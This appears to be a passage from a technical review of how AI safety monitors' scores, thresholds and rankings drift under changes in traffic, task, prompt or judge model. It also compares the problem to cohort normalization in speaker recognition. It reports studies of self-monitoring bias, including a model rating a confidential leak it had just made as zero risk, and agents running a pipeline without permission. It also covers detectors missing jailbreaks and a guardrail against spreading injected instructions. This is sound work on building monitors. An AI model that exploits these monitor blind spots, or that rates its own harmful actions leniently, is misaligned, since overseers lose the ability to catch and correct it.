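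*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to separate these explanations for judgements of quality. Models from four families, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, compared pairs of answers in 9,312 trials. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others mostly measured how good each family's answers were (a correlation of 0.95), and made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi hardly at all. The study therefore kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Yi's answers, for example, got 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% on average from the other three. Measured this way, judges from all four families favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Familiarity seems to be involved, since text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per token, and accounting for predictability shrank the estimated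 effect by 61%.

Other studies of quality judgements mostly also find that models favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical answers, all eight judges ranked their own model's answers higher than outside judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. But *Play Favorites* (2025) found almost no self-bias in some older Claude models, and Llama 3 8B was harsher on its own answers than on other models' answers.

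There is less evidence on safety scores, and it is less alarming. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, compared the failure rates that individual judges assigned to each model and found no strong pattern of judges being lenient towards models from their own family. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro when used as the only judge. It was also the least stable judge and agreed least with human ratings. This comparison doesn't separate bias from real differences in safety as well as Awuni and colleagues' method does, so it could have missed a small bias.

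A much larger effect appears when a model rates an action it has just taken. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate code and other actions. The model rated each action either in a fresh conversation, where it was presented as material from the user, or directly after producing it. Ratings separated working code patches from faulty ones with an AUROC of 0.99 in the fresh conversation, 0.89 when the model rated its own patch in the same turn, and 0.92 when it did so in the next turn. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in the fresh conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them. Merely telling a model that it had written the action made little difference.

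The bias was weak or absent when the actions came from another model or from people, as they do in most ready-made test sets. Khullar and colleagues warn that developers who test a self-monitor on such a set may choose the wrong threshold. A threshold that catches most of the dangerous actions in the test set will miss more of the model's own, because the bias lowers their scores.

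## What happens to scores when the task, the traffic or the monitor changes

The false-positive rate can change even if the operator never updates the monitored model. Users may start sending different kinds of prompts, the operator may give the model a new task, or an engineer may reword the monitor's instructions or switch the model that the monitor runs on. Like an update to the monitored model, each of these changes can move scores across the threshold, worsen the ranking, or both.

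### New traffic

A curated dataset is a convenient place to set a threshold, since its prompts are public and known to be harmless. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured what happens when such a threshold meets real users. They ran five jailbreak detectors on four open-weight chat models. MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and an ordinary linear probe use signals from inside the model, while windowed perplexity measures how improbable the prompt's text is. For each combination of detector and model, they chose the threshold that flagged 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then applied it to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts, and got these false-positive rates:

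| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Only HiddenDetect on Mistral stayed within the 5% false-positive target. With just 200 prompts to set the threshold, a rate of up to about 9% could arise by chance, but 16 of the 20 combinations exceeded that. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 exceeded 5%. The small sample is not the main cause, because when Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat, the false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts was lower than with the Dolly threshold.

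Part of the gap is specific to two detectors, MTK and the linear probe. Their 800 benign reference prompts include 300 from Dolly, and new Dolly prompts get lower scores than users' prompts, so a threshold set on Dolly is too low for users' prompts. This can't explain the results for GradSafe and windowed perplexity, which don't have Dolly among their reference data. Real prompts differ from curated ones in many ways, and the study doesn't show which differences raise the scores. Some of the "false" alarms on WildChat may be correct, because an automatic process labelled those prompts as benign, but removing the prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

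A text classifier's false-positive rate can vary even more between kinds of benign traffic. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, ran the guard model WildGuard on three sets of harmless inputs. It flagged 0.3% of ordinary instructions, 1.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest and 75% of the prompts in OR-Bench, which are written to look harmful. Any single false-positive rate quoted for this guard therefore depends on the mix of traffic used to measure it.

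Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brings the false-positive rate back to roughly 5%, but the monitor then detects fewer attacks. MTK's average detection rate across twelve jailbreak families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. The original rates depended on a threshold that also flagged a great many harmless prompts.

The averages don't show the near-total failures on some attack families. One family, SAA, adds an adversarial suffix to a harmful request. On Llama-2, MTK ranked these attacks well, with an AUROC of 0.942, but detected only 11.4% of them at the new threshold. This can happen when attack scores cluster just below the threshold. If every attack got the same score and 5.8% of benign prompts scored higher, the AUROC would be 0.942, but a threshold that only 5% of benign prompts exceed would miss every attack. The actual scores were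 nearly that concentrated. When the realised false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, detection of SAA rose from 11.4% to 100%.

For such a family, a tiny change in benign traffic can determine whether the monitor works at all. Detection gets worse with a stricter false-positive target. With thresholds set for 1% false positives on real users' prompts, no detector that uses the model's internals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although the best average AUROC was 0.962. The attackers in these tests used published prompts and had not adapted them to the detectors.

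### A new task

Sadhu and colleagues tested how far a monitor can travel between tasks that resemble each other. Their cases come from 20 regulatory domains, including data protection, health privacy and finance, and each consists of a rule and a scenario that either complies with it or breaks it. For each domain, they averaged the activations of Llama-3.2-1B on compliant cases, subtracted the average for violations, and used the resulting direction as a probe. A case's score is the projection of its activations onto that direction. (High scores mean compliance here, so the alarm goes off below the threshold.)

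They then applied each domain's probe and threshold to every other domain, which gives 380 ordered pairs. The probes ranked cases almost as well in other domains, with AUROC averaging 0.943 across domains compared with 0.952 within a domain, and never falling below 0.79. The thresholds transferred much less reliably. A threshold that gave 5% false positives in its own domain gave a median of 7% in other domains, but the 95th percentile was 26% to 31%, so in about one pair in twenty the monitor wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the compliant cases.

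With a threshold midway between the two classes, average accuracy fell only from 90.3% to 88.0%, but accuracy in the worst pairs was 55.6%, close to chance. After Sadhu and colleagues converted the scores to probabilities, the expected calibration error also rose, from 2.3 points within a domain to 15.6 points across domains.

Some of the spread must be noise, because each test set has only 16 to 100 pairs of compliant and violating cases. In the smallest set, one compliant case changes the false-positive rate by 6 percentage points. Sadhu and colleagues therefore report percentiles instead of the single worst result, along with a subset of 210 pairs that depends less on small samples. The study doesn't show how much of the remaining shift comes from a domain's subject and how much from the way its cases are written.

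The direction seems to transfer so well because the probe detects scenarios that sound like violations, whatever the rule is, and that signal is much the same in finance as in health care. When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule from every case and fitted the probe again, AUROC was 0.955, no worse than before. Using a rule from the wrong domain did no harm either. But between regulatory compliance and general safety data such as toxic chat, ranking fell to chance, with an AUROC of 0.55 one way and 0.48 the other, which no change of threshold can fix.

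Ready-made guard models had trouble with the same cases, mostly because of their thresholds. They had been trained to find unsafe content, and at the thresholds they came with, they caught only 8% to 22% of the regulatory violations. Sadhu and colleagues then set new thresholds with ten labelled pairs from the target domain:

| Guard | AUROC | F1 at original threshold | F1 at new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
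| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.908 | 0.158 | 0.804 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.875 | 0.124 | 0.715 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.749 | 0.265 | 0.580 |

Qwen3Guard looked almost useless on this task until it had a suitable threshold. Llama Guard 3 improved too, but it ranks examples less accurately, which limits how well it can perform at any threshold.

In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of a threshold failing while the ranking holds. They presented three models of 24 to 32 billion parameters with the same workplace scenarios as two tasks. In one, the model judged whether a proposed action should be allowed or blocked. In the other, it had to choose its own next action from a list of tools. They trained a linear probe on activations from the judging task to separate permitted from prohibited actions, then applied it unchanged to activations from the acting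 task.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of benign cases that the monitor lets through, so a monitor that gives every case the same verdict gets 0.5.

| Model | AUROC on the acting task | Balanced accuracy, old threshold | Balanced accuracy, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.972 |
| Gemma3-27B | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.997 | 0.521 | 0.924 |

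On Qwen and Gemma, the probe ranked the cases perfectly, but all the scores had moved to one side of the old threshold, so the monitor would have flagged everything or nothing. Chen and colleagues chose each new threshold using only 12 scenarios from the acting task, in two versions each. This was enough because the two classes barely overlapped.

These results are for selected layers, and the test scenarios resembled the training scenarios. In a stricter test using whole families of scenarios that were new to the probe, the best AUROC on the acting task was 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral. In real deployments, the probe would probably also rank cases less accurately. The two presentations also differ in wording and format, so the shift can't be attributed only to the difference between judging and acting.

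*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) describes a monitor that could not be fixed by changing its threshold. The monitor, DonkeyRail, is a public guardrail against injected instructions that spread from one AI agent to the next through their messages. It measures how much the wording of an agent's reply overlaps with the records the agent has retrieved, and treats high overlap as a sign that an instruction is spreading. Xiao tested it on email replies by two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol.

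For each model, Xiao collected 192 legitimate replies and set the threshold just above the fourth-highest score, which allows at most three false alarms. There were none, so the four highest scores must have been tied. On 192 new legitimate replies, the guardrail raised 15 false alarms for Luna (7.8%) and 69 for Sol (35.9%). The new replies answered differently worded requests and drew on records in a different format. Because the wording and the format changed together, it is unclear which one raised the scores.

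The stricter threshold also eliminated nearly all the detections. Luna produced 19 replies that passed on a working instruction, meaning one that the next two agents both carried out. DonkeyRail caught 11 of these replies at its default threshold and one at the stricter one. Sol passed on no working instructions, so it has no detection rate. DonkeyRail's scores separated harmful Luna replies from legitimate ones poorly, with an AUROC of 0.64, and 0.41 in an earlier collection, because an agent that quotes an email on request also copies the email's wording into a legitimate reply.

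Xiao's results also show how strongly a false-positive rate can depend on the mix of tasks. At the default threshold, DonkeyRail flagged all 96 of Sol's replies to requests for quotation or reuse of a template, but only 2 of its 96 acknowledgements and paraphrases. Half of the test requests called for copying, so the overall false-positive rate was 51%. If only 5% had, DonkeyRail would flag about 7% of Sol's legitimate replies at the same threshold. Sol probably got more alarms than Luna because it was better at copying. It reproduced the requested text in full in 93 of the 96 copying tasks, compared with 30 for Luna.

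### A new prompt for the monitor

Rewording a monitor's instructions can change its scores even when the task stays the same. Weng, Li and Martin (2026) measured this effect in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*. They asked seven models that read both images and text to classify inputs as unsafe or safe. The score was the probability that the model's first token would be "unsafe". Each model was given 15 wordings of the same instruction, with the labels, their meanings and the position of the answer kept fixed.

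For a given input, the scores from the 15 wordings had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. If an input's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, about three in ten wordings would set off an alarm with a threshold of 0.7. The inputs whose scores varied most were also the ones the models misclassified most often. Small differences in phrasing were enough to change the scores, since 87% of the variance arose between prompts that allowed the same form of answer.

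A standard deviation doesn't show whether a wording raises all the scores, which a new threshold would correct, or reorders them. At least some wordings did damage the ranking. For two of the seven models, Weng and colleagues picked the wording with the best log loss, a measure that punishes confident errors, but that wording ranked the training images worse than chance (AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.37). Its log loss was best because its scores were less confident when they were wrong.

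Averaging the scores from all 15 wordings gave better probabilities than the best single wording in 13 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, but took 15 times as many queries. Averaging three wordings gave about 60% of the typical improvement. Better probabilities did not make thresholds transfer between benchmarks, however. Thresholds set for 5% false positives on one benchmark produced false positive rates of 5.4% to 6.0% on held-out images from that benchmark and 16.2% to 17.4% on a second. After calibration with labelled data from the first benchmark, the rates on the second were 17.4% to 19.5%. The second benchmark pairs images with text queries and needed slightly different prompts, so both the data and the wording changed in this comparison.

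Hu tested text moderation by rewording the policy in the prompt for four models on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the main kind of error, whether false alarms or missed harmful content, stayed the same. However, Weng and colleagues note that the false-alarm rate changed by as much as 48 percentage points. Hu also swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". This reversed the main kind of error in four combinations, all involving Gemma-2-9B or OLMo-2-7B.

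Apollo Research tested larger edits by removing one component at a time from its long prompt for rating coding agents, using 1,094 records of agents' work and three judge models. The full prompt's ratings differed from the reference ratings by 0.975 points on average, with a rank correlation of 0.827.

| Removed from the prompt | Change in average error | Change in rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
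| Worked example | +0.045 | +0.007 |
| Rubric describing each score | +0.084 | +0.003 |
| Instruction to write out the reasoning | +0.254 | −0.073 |
| Everything except the reasoning procedure | +0.471 | −0.021 |

Changes of up to about 0.04 in error and 0.05 in correlation could be noise. So removing the rubric or the example changed the ratings but left their order intact, while removing the written reasoning made both worse. Stripping the prompt down to the reasoning procedure increased the error by almost half, with no clear loss of ranking. Many other edits made little difference, and the prompt worked about as well without the definition of the failure, the questions about context and the lists of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

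The error measure has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a threshold of 7 would produce more or fewer alarms after an edit. The test also favours the rubric, because the pipeline of language models that produced the reference ratings used the same rubric.

Activation probes have no instructions, but they can be just as sensitive to how the operator lays out the text. Sadhu and colleagues' probe reads the activations at the last token. Paraphrasing the template around the scenario left the probe's AUROC at about 0.947, but moving the rule to the end, so that the text no longer ended with the scenario, reduced it to 0.668.

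MTK also depends on its reference prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of its 800 malicious references with prompts that resembled SAA attacks, and set a new 5% threshold each time. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same replacement reduced detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. Replacing the references with ordinary malicious prompts had much smaller effects, so the content of the new references caused most of the change. Because each version had its own threshold, the changes in detection reflect changes in how MTK ranked the prompts, at least among scores high enough to trigger the alarm.

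### Ratings from 1 to 10

Whole-number ratings make small changes in a monitor hard to correct, because many cases share each score. Suppose a monitor rates 10,000 benign runs of an agent and gives 7,000 of them a 1, 2,000 a 2, 600 a 3, 250 a 4, 100 a 5 and 50 a 6 or higher. A threshold of 5 produces 1.5% false positives and a threshold of 6 produces 0.5%, so an operator who wants 1% has no threshold that produces it.

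A monitor might flag 1.5% of benign runs at a threshold of 5. If a new version rates every run one point higher, the same threshold flags 4%, and raising it to 6 restores the original rate. If the new version is only slightly stricter and gives a 5 to half of the runs that used to get a 4, a threshold of 5 flags 2.75% of benign runs and a threshold of 6 flags 0.5%, so no threshold restores the original rate.

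Tied scores also lose information about order. If 120 runs in a batch get a 9 and reviewers have time for 50, they can't use the ratings to choose which 50 to read. A coarse monitor can therefore have a respectable AUROC and still leave the cases nearest the threshold unsorted.

Hu's comparison of models' stated confidence with their token probabilities shows the trade-off. Stated confidence, on a scale of 1 to 10, was the better guide to how often the models were right overall, with calibration errors of 4 to 19 points against 13 to 37 for token probabilities. But for all six general-purpose models, token probabilities were better at identifying answers likely to be wrong. The coarse scale may not be the only reason, since stated confidence and token probabilities are different signals.

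### A new judge model

A provider may retire the model that runs a monitoring prompt, or an operator may switch to a cheaper one. Apollo Research describes two coding sessions that show how such a change can affect the ratings. In the first, mentioned earlier, an agent ran a full production pipeline without permission. In the second, an agent saved a website token in a configuration file after correctly noting that tokens of this type are public by design.

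| Judge | Unauthorised pipeline | Public token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference rating | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

With a threshold of 7, the Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro flag neither session, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 flag only the pipeline, and GPT-5.5 flags both. Lowering the threshold to 5 would let Claude Sonnet 5 separate the two sessions, but no threshold would separate them for Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5, because each gives both sessions the same rating.

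Apollo Research chose these sessions to illustrate disagreement, and they are not typical. Across all 2,904 sessions, Opus 4.8's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference, and GPT-5.5's correlation was only slightly lower. The better judges agree fairly well on which sessions are worse, even though some are consistently harsher than others. A judge can also be too harsh at one end of the scale and too lenient at the other, so adding a constant to its ratings won't align them with its predecessor's. Averaging repeated ratings from the same judge helps little, because it reduces random variation but not the judge's bias.

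Apollo Research doesn't report false-positive rates before and after a switch of monitor model, but Hu's data allow two such comparisons, with the same prompt and about 700 benign and 700 harmful items. When GPT-5.4 mini replaced GPT-4.1 mini, the false-positive rate rose from 5.7% to 9.7%, and the share of harmful items missed fell from 24.9% to 19.4%. Hu ran each model only once.

The second comparison is between Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it that DeepSeek trained to reason. False positives fell from 84.8% to 16.5%, while misses rose from 7.7% to 20.8%. Accuracy rose from 54% to 82%, so the change did more than trade false positives for misses. But the reasoning version wrote out its thoughts before deciding and the original did not, so the new weights and the new procedure both contributed.

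### Damage to ranking and thresholds

In the table, "threshold" means error rates at the old threshold changed, and "ranking" means the monitor became worse at separating harmful cases from benign ones.

| What changed | What it damaged | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Curated prompts to real users' prompts | Threshold; no before-and-after comparison of ranking | MTK's false positives went from 5% to between 11.6% and 27.2% (Tehabsim and colleagues) |
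| One regulatory domain to another | Threshold | AUROC 0.952 to 0.943; false positives from 5% to a median of 7%, and 26% to 31% at the 95th percentile (Sadhu and colleagues) |
| Compliance data to safety data, or the reverse | Both | AUROC fell to 0.55 and 0.48 (Sadhu and colleagues) |
| Judging an action to taking it | Threshold; probably some ranking on new kinds of scenario | AUROC near 1 with balanced accuracy near 0.5 (Chen and colleagues) |
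| New request templates and record formats | Threshold; ranking was already poor | False positives from 0% to 7.8% and 35.9% (Xiao) |
| One image benchmark to another | Threshold; no direct test of ranking | False positives from a 5% target to between 16.2% and 17.4% (Weng and colleagues) |
| Wording of the monitor's prompt | Both, for some wordings | Standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 per input; some wordings ranked worse than chance (Weng and colleagues) |
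| Rubric or worked example removed | Level of the ratings, and so probably the threshold | Error rose by 0.084 and 0.045 points with no loss of rank correlation (Apollo Research) |
| Written reasoning removed | Both | Error rose by 0.254 points and rank correlation fell by 0.073 (Apollo Research) |
| Reference prompts replaced | Ranking, for better or worse by attack family | Detection of SAA on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100% at a re-set threshold (Tehabsim and colleagues) |
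| Judge model replaced | Threshold; ranking can improve or worsen | False positives from 5.7% to 9.7%, and from 84.8% to 16.5% (Hu) |

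## Normalizing scores against a cohort, as speaker recognition does

Most of the changes covered so far moved scores across the threshold but left their order largely intact. Speaker recognition engineers have dealt with the same problem since the 1990s, usually by normalizing scores. The software scores a set of reference recordings, called a cohort, and uses the mean and standard deviation of those scores to rescale each new score.

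### One threshold for every voice

A speaker verification system checks whether a caller is who they claim to be. A customer enrolls by recording some speech, and the system builds a speaker model, e, from it. When somebody later calls under that customer's name, the system compares the new recording, t, with the model and computes a score, s(e, t). The caller gets in if the score reaches a threshold, which is normally the same for every customer. The system is meant to detect the true speaker, so a true speaker corresponds to a harmful case in monitoring and an impostor to a benign one. Accepting an impostor is a false positive, and rejecting a true speaker is a miss.

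Speakers' scores follow different distributions, so a shared threshold gives them different error rates. *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves* (Doddington, Liggett and colleagues, 1998) names four kinds of speaker. Sheep are the ordinary speakers, for whom the system works as intended. Goats get low scores against their own models, so they cause many of the misses. Lambs are easy to imitate, so other people's recordings score high against their models. Wolves are good at imitating, so their recordings score high against other people's models.

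Doddington and colleagues looked for these types of speaker in data from an evaluation by NIST, the American standards institute. They used only women's voices, recorded with one type of microphone so that differences in equipment wouldn't affect the results. The speakers differed significantly in all three ways. Among 39 women with enough recordings, the most goat-like quarter accounted for 75% of the misses. That figure is rough because it was measured at a threshold that produced only 1% misses, a handful of errors in a dataset with 535 true-speaker trials.

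They thought speakers probably vary along a continuum rather than falling into separate classes. Some of the differences might also come from the phone a person uses, for example, rather than the voice. *The Biometric Menagerie* (2012), which studies iris recognition, found that who counts as a wolf or a lamb depends on the system's settings as well as on the people. An offset therefore depends on both the speaker and the scoring system.

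### The formulas

Z-norm, short for zero normalization, corrects for the enrolled speaker. The cohort consists of other people's recordings, and the system scores each of them against e's model. If these impostor scores have mean μ_e and standard deviation σ_e, the normalized score is

Z(e, t) = (s(e, t) − μ_e) / σ_e.

A lamb has a high μ_e, so the formula subtracts more from every score against the lamb's model. The system can compute both statistics at enrollment, before anyone calls.

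T-norm, or test normalization, corrects for the recording. Here the cohort consists of other people's speaker models, and the system scores the test recording against each of them:

T(e, t) = (s(e, t) − μ_t) / σ_t.

This normalization removes a wolf's advantage and any effect the phone line has on all of a recording's scores. The system must repeat it for every call.

ZT-norm applies both corrections in turn. The system Z-normalizes the caller's score, and also the score of t against each model in the cohort, using that model's own impostor statistics. It then T-normalizes the result:

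ZT(e, t) = (Z(e, t) − μ′_t) / σ′_t,

where μ′_t and σ′_t are the mean and standard deviation of the Z-normalized cohort scores. The method needs a cohort of recordings, a cohort of speaker models, and the scores of each against the other.

S-norm, or symmetric normalization, is the average of the two simple corrections:

S(e, t) = ½ [Z(e, t) + T(e, t)].

It suits systems in which swapping e and t leaves the score unchanged.

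Adaptive S-norm uses the same formula but computes each mean and standard deviation from only the highest cohort scores, typically the top 200 or so. These belong to the people who sound most like the speaker or the recording. In *Analysis of Score Normalization in Multilingual Speaker Recognition*, Matějka, Novotný and colleagues (2017) also tried a variant that computes the speaker's mean and standard deviation from the cohort members closest to the recording, and vice versa. It performed about equally well.

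The updated monitor from the first section shows the effect of Z-norm. Its benign scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2, so a normalized threshold of 2.326 corresponds to a raw score of 0.5 + 1.2 × 2.326 = 3.29. On the model before the update, where the benign mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, the same normalized threshold corresponds to a raw score of 2.326. The false-positive rate is 1% on both.

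Detection is also 75% on both, but only because the harmful scores in this example moved the same way as the benign ones. Z-norm keeps a score's rank among benign cases constant, but its likelihood ratio still changes if only the harmful scores move.

For a single speaker, Z-norm preserves the order of the scores, but it can change the order when scores from many speakers are pooled. This is why normalization can reduce speaker recognition error rates, which researchers usually compute over all speakers together. For the safety monitor, if equal amounts of traffic come from the old and the updated model, the pooled raw scores have an AUROC of 0.977. Normalizing each model's scores first raises this to 0.983, the value for either model alone. T-norm can also reorder the recordings for a single speaker, since each recording has its own mean.

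### Why cohort scores carry information

Many of these methods came from trial and error. *A Generative Model for Score Normalization in Speaker Recognition* (Swart and Brümmer, 2017) derives when they should help. If a raw score is already the exact log-likelihood ratio, computed with the parameters that generated the data, cohort scores add nothing. They come from other people, so they could only help by improving the system's parameter estimates, which are already exact. Swart and Brümmer call this result the "normalization killer equation".

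Real systems fall short of this ideal because they may have been trained on recordings in other languages or from other phone lines, or may use approximations to save computation. The cohort's scores then show how the system behaves under current conditions, which helps interpret a new score.

Swart and Brümmer built a model on this idea. Each raw score is

s_ij = μ + α·x_i + β·y_j + noise,

where x_i is a hidden offset for enrolled speaker i and y_j is one for recording j. The constants μ, α and β and the size of the noise take one set of values for true speakers and another for impostors. The model estimates the hidden offsets from the cohort scores and then computes a log likelihood ratio. On RSR 2015, a collection in which 300 people read set phrases, it did as well as ZT-norm or better, even though it can only shift scores and cannot stretch them.

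In the women's data, the hidden offsets accounted for about 13% of the variance in impostor scores and 48% of the variance in true-speaker scores, so speakers' own scores varied from person to person much more than impostors' scores did. Z-norm subtracts only the impostor offset, which would leave much of that variation in place.

This kind of model also makes smaller corrections when the cohort is small. The simplest version, which has a single offset per speaker, removes a fraction n·a / (n·a + v) of the gap between a speaker's cohort mean and the overall mean, where n is the number of cohort scores, a is the variance of the offsets, and v is the variance of individual scores around a speaker's own mean. With a = 0.25 and v = 1, it removes half the gap when there are four cohort scores and 90% when there are 36.

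In *A Unified Framework for Score Normalization Techniques*, Mariéthoz and Bengio (2005) derived Z-norm and T-norm from a likelihood ratio to find out what the two methods assume. They modeled the true speaker's scores and the impostors' scores as normal distributions with the same standard deviation, σ, and set the true speaker's mean equal to the observed score, s. The logarithm of the ratio is then (s − μ)² / 2σ², where μ is the impostor mean. For scores above μ, a threshold on this quantity is equivalent to a threshold on the normalized score, (s − μ)/σ. The derivation shows that neither method uses data on how true speakers score, so neither can identify a goat (a speaker the system often fails to recognize).

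### Measured gains and failures

Normalization still improves modern systems on standard tests. In *Pushing the Frontiers of Self-Distillation Prototypes Network* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the equal error rate on one list of trials from VoxCeleb, a public speech collection, fell from 1.63% with raw scores to 1.37% with either Z-norm or T-norm, and to 1.29% with adaptive S-norm. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false positives are equally common.

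Normalization can improve one measure of performance while worsening another. In *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Back-End for Speaker Verification* (Li and Lee, 2026), adaptive S-norm reduced one system's equal error rate from 0.94% to 0.84% but increased its minimum detection cost from 0.100 to 0.111. The second measure is a weighted sum of the two error rates at the best threshold, and this test weighted false positives heavily. *The awe and mystery of t-norm* (Navratil and Ramaswamy, 2003) explains how such mixed results can arise with T-norm, which tilts the curve that plots misses against false positives, so performance may improve at one end and worsen at the other.

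Both measures use a threshold chosen after the scores are known. They show that normalization made pooled scores easier to separate, but not that a threshold set in advance would have worked.

Mirghafori and Heck (2002), in *An Adaptive Speaker Verification System*, did set thresholds in advance, and their problem is the closest precedent for a monitored model that keeps changing. Their system updated a customer's speaker model after each call it accepted. This made the model more accurate, but it also raised everyone's scores against it, impostors' included. They therefore recomputed the Z-norm statistics after every update. These are the results before and after eight rounds of updates, with the threshold fixed:

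| | False positives | Misses | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Z-norm | 1.10% to 4.23% | 25.4% to 1.4% | 7.1% to 2.3% |
| With Z-norm | 1.10% to 1.26% | 33.7% to 7.0% | 7.8% to 3.1% |

Z-norm kept false positives almost level but increased misses. A stricter effective threshold explains part of the increase, but the equal error rate also rose, so the normalized scores separated speakers less well. Mirghafori and Heck considered this acceptable because each accepted impostor could corrupt the speaker model further. However, their test does not isolate the effect of recomputing the statistics, because they blended 90% of the mean from enrollment with 10% of the new one. They did this because the cohort's mean drifted faster than that of the actual impostors.

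*Using the Enrollment Gallery as Evidence* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest recent failure. The task is to label each segment of a long recording with the name of an enrolled speaker, or to reject it if the speaker is not enrolled. The tests used a corpus of real Korean meetings and a synthetic benchmark made from audiobooks. The external cohort contained 2,170 short clips from a public collection, and the enrolled cohort contained the other enrolled speakers. The table gives the percentage of segments that the system labelled correctly when it wrongly accepted 1% of the unknown voices.

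| Method | Meetings, external cohort | Meetings, enrolled cohort | Synthetic, external cohort | Synthetic, enrolled cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalization | 81.6 | 81.6 | 87.9 | 87.9 |
| Z-norm | 85.3 | 41.7 | 81.3 | 82.2 |
| T-norm | 85.4 | 47.8 | 80.3 | 80.7 |
| S-norm | 85.4 | 46.3 | 82.3 | 84.0 |
| Adaptive S-norm | 82.8 | 77.4 | 83.2 | 80.8 |

With the external cohort, the three plain methods gained about 4 points on the meetings, but all four methods lost between 5 and 8 points on the synthetic benchmark. According to Heo and colleagues, the audiobooks sound so uniform that there was little to correct, and the cohort sounded quite unlike them, so normalization mostly added noise. This agrees with Swart and Brümmer's account, in which cohort scores help only if there is a mismatch and the cohort reveals it.

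### Choosing the cohort

The enrolled cohort cut accuracy on the meetings roughly in half, even though its recordings came from the same rooms and microphones as the material to be labelled. Many speakers had enrolled from the same meeting, and recordings that share a room and a microphone get higher scores against each other whoever is talking. A speaker who enrolled alongside many colleagues therefore had a high cohort mean. Z-norm subtracted this mean from all of that speaker's scores, including those for recordings from other meetings, which had not been inflated this way. As a result, the system rejected most of what these people said. Speakers who had enrolled alone had low cohort means, so Z-norm subtracted less from their scores, and the false positives concentrated on them.

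A monitor's cohort can go wrong in the same way. Suppose benign coding sessions average 1 on some monitor and benign chats average 0, each with a standard deviation of 1, whichever model produced them. An operator normalizes model A with coding sessions and model B with chats, then uses both for chat. A normalized threshold of 2.326 is a raw threshold of 3.326 on A and 2.326 on B. If harmful chats average 3, detection is 37% on A and 75% on B, and A's false-positive rate is 0.04% instead of 1%. The models behave identically, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of cohorts.

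Matějka and colleagues measured how much a matching cohort matters. They used a 2016 NIST evaluation with phone calls in Tagalog and Cantonese, while most of the system's training data was in other languages. Without normalization, the minimum detection cost (lower is better) was 0.954.

| Cohort | S-norm | Adaptive S-norm |
|---|---|---|
| Older recordings, mostly in other languages | 0.879 | 0.892 |
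| Unlabelled recordings like those in the test | 0.748 | 0.680 |
| Both together | 0.829 | 0.677 |

The mismatched cohort helped a little, and the matched one helped much more. Adding mismatched recordings to the matched ones hurt plain S-norm but not the adaptive version, which selected the relevant recordings automatically. Averaged over all the test data, 68% of the recordings it selected were in the right language and 92% were of the right gender. The best result was about 30% better than no normalization. On an English test, by contrast, cohorts in the wrong languages made the system perform worse than with raw scores.

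Even small mismatches between the cohort and the impostors can shift the false-positive rate. In Mirghafori and Heck's English test, both groups spoke the digits zero to nine, and the false-positive rate was 4.23% against a target of 4%. In the Japanese test, the two groups spoke different strings of digits, and the rate was 5.97% against the same target. Mirghafori and Heck also tried choosing cohort recordings that were as different from one another as possible, but random selection worked better, perhaps because choosing for difference favoured outliers.

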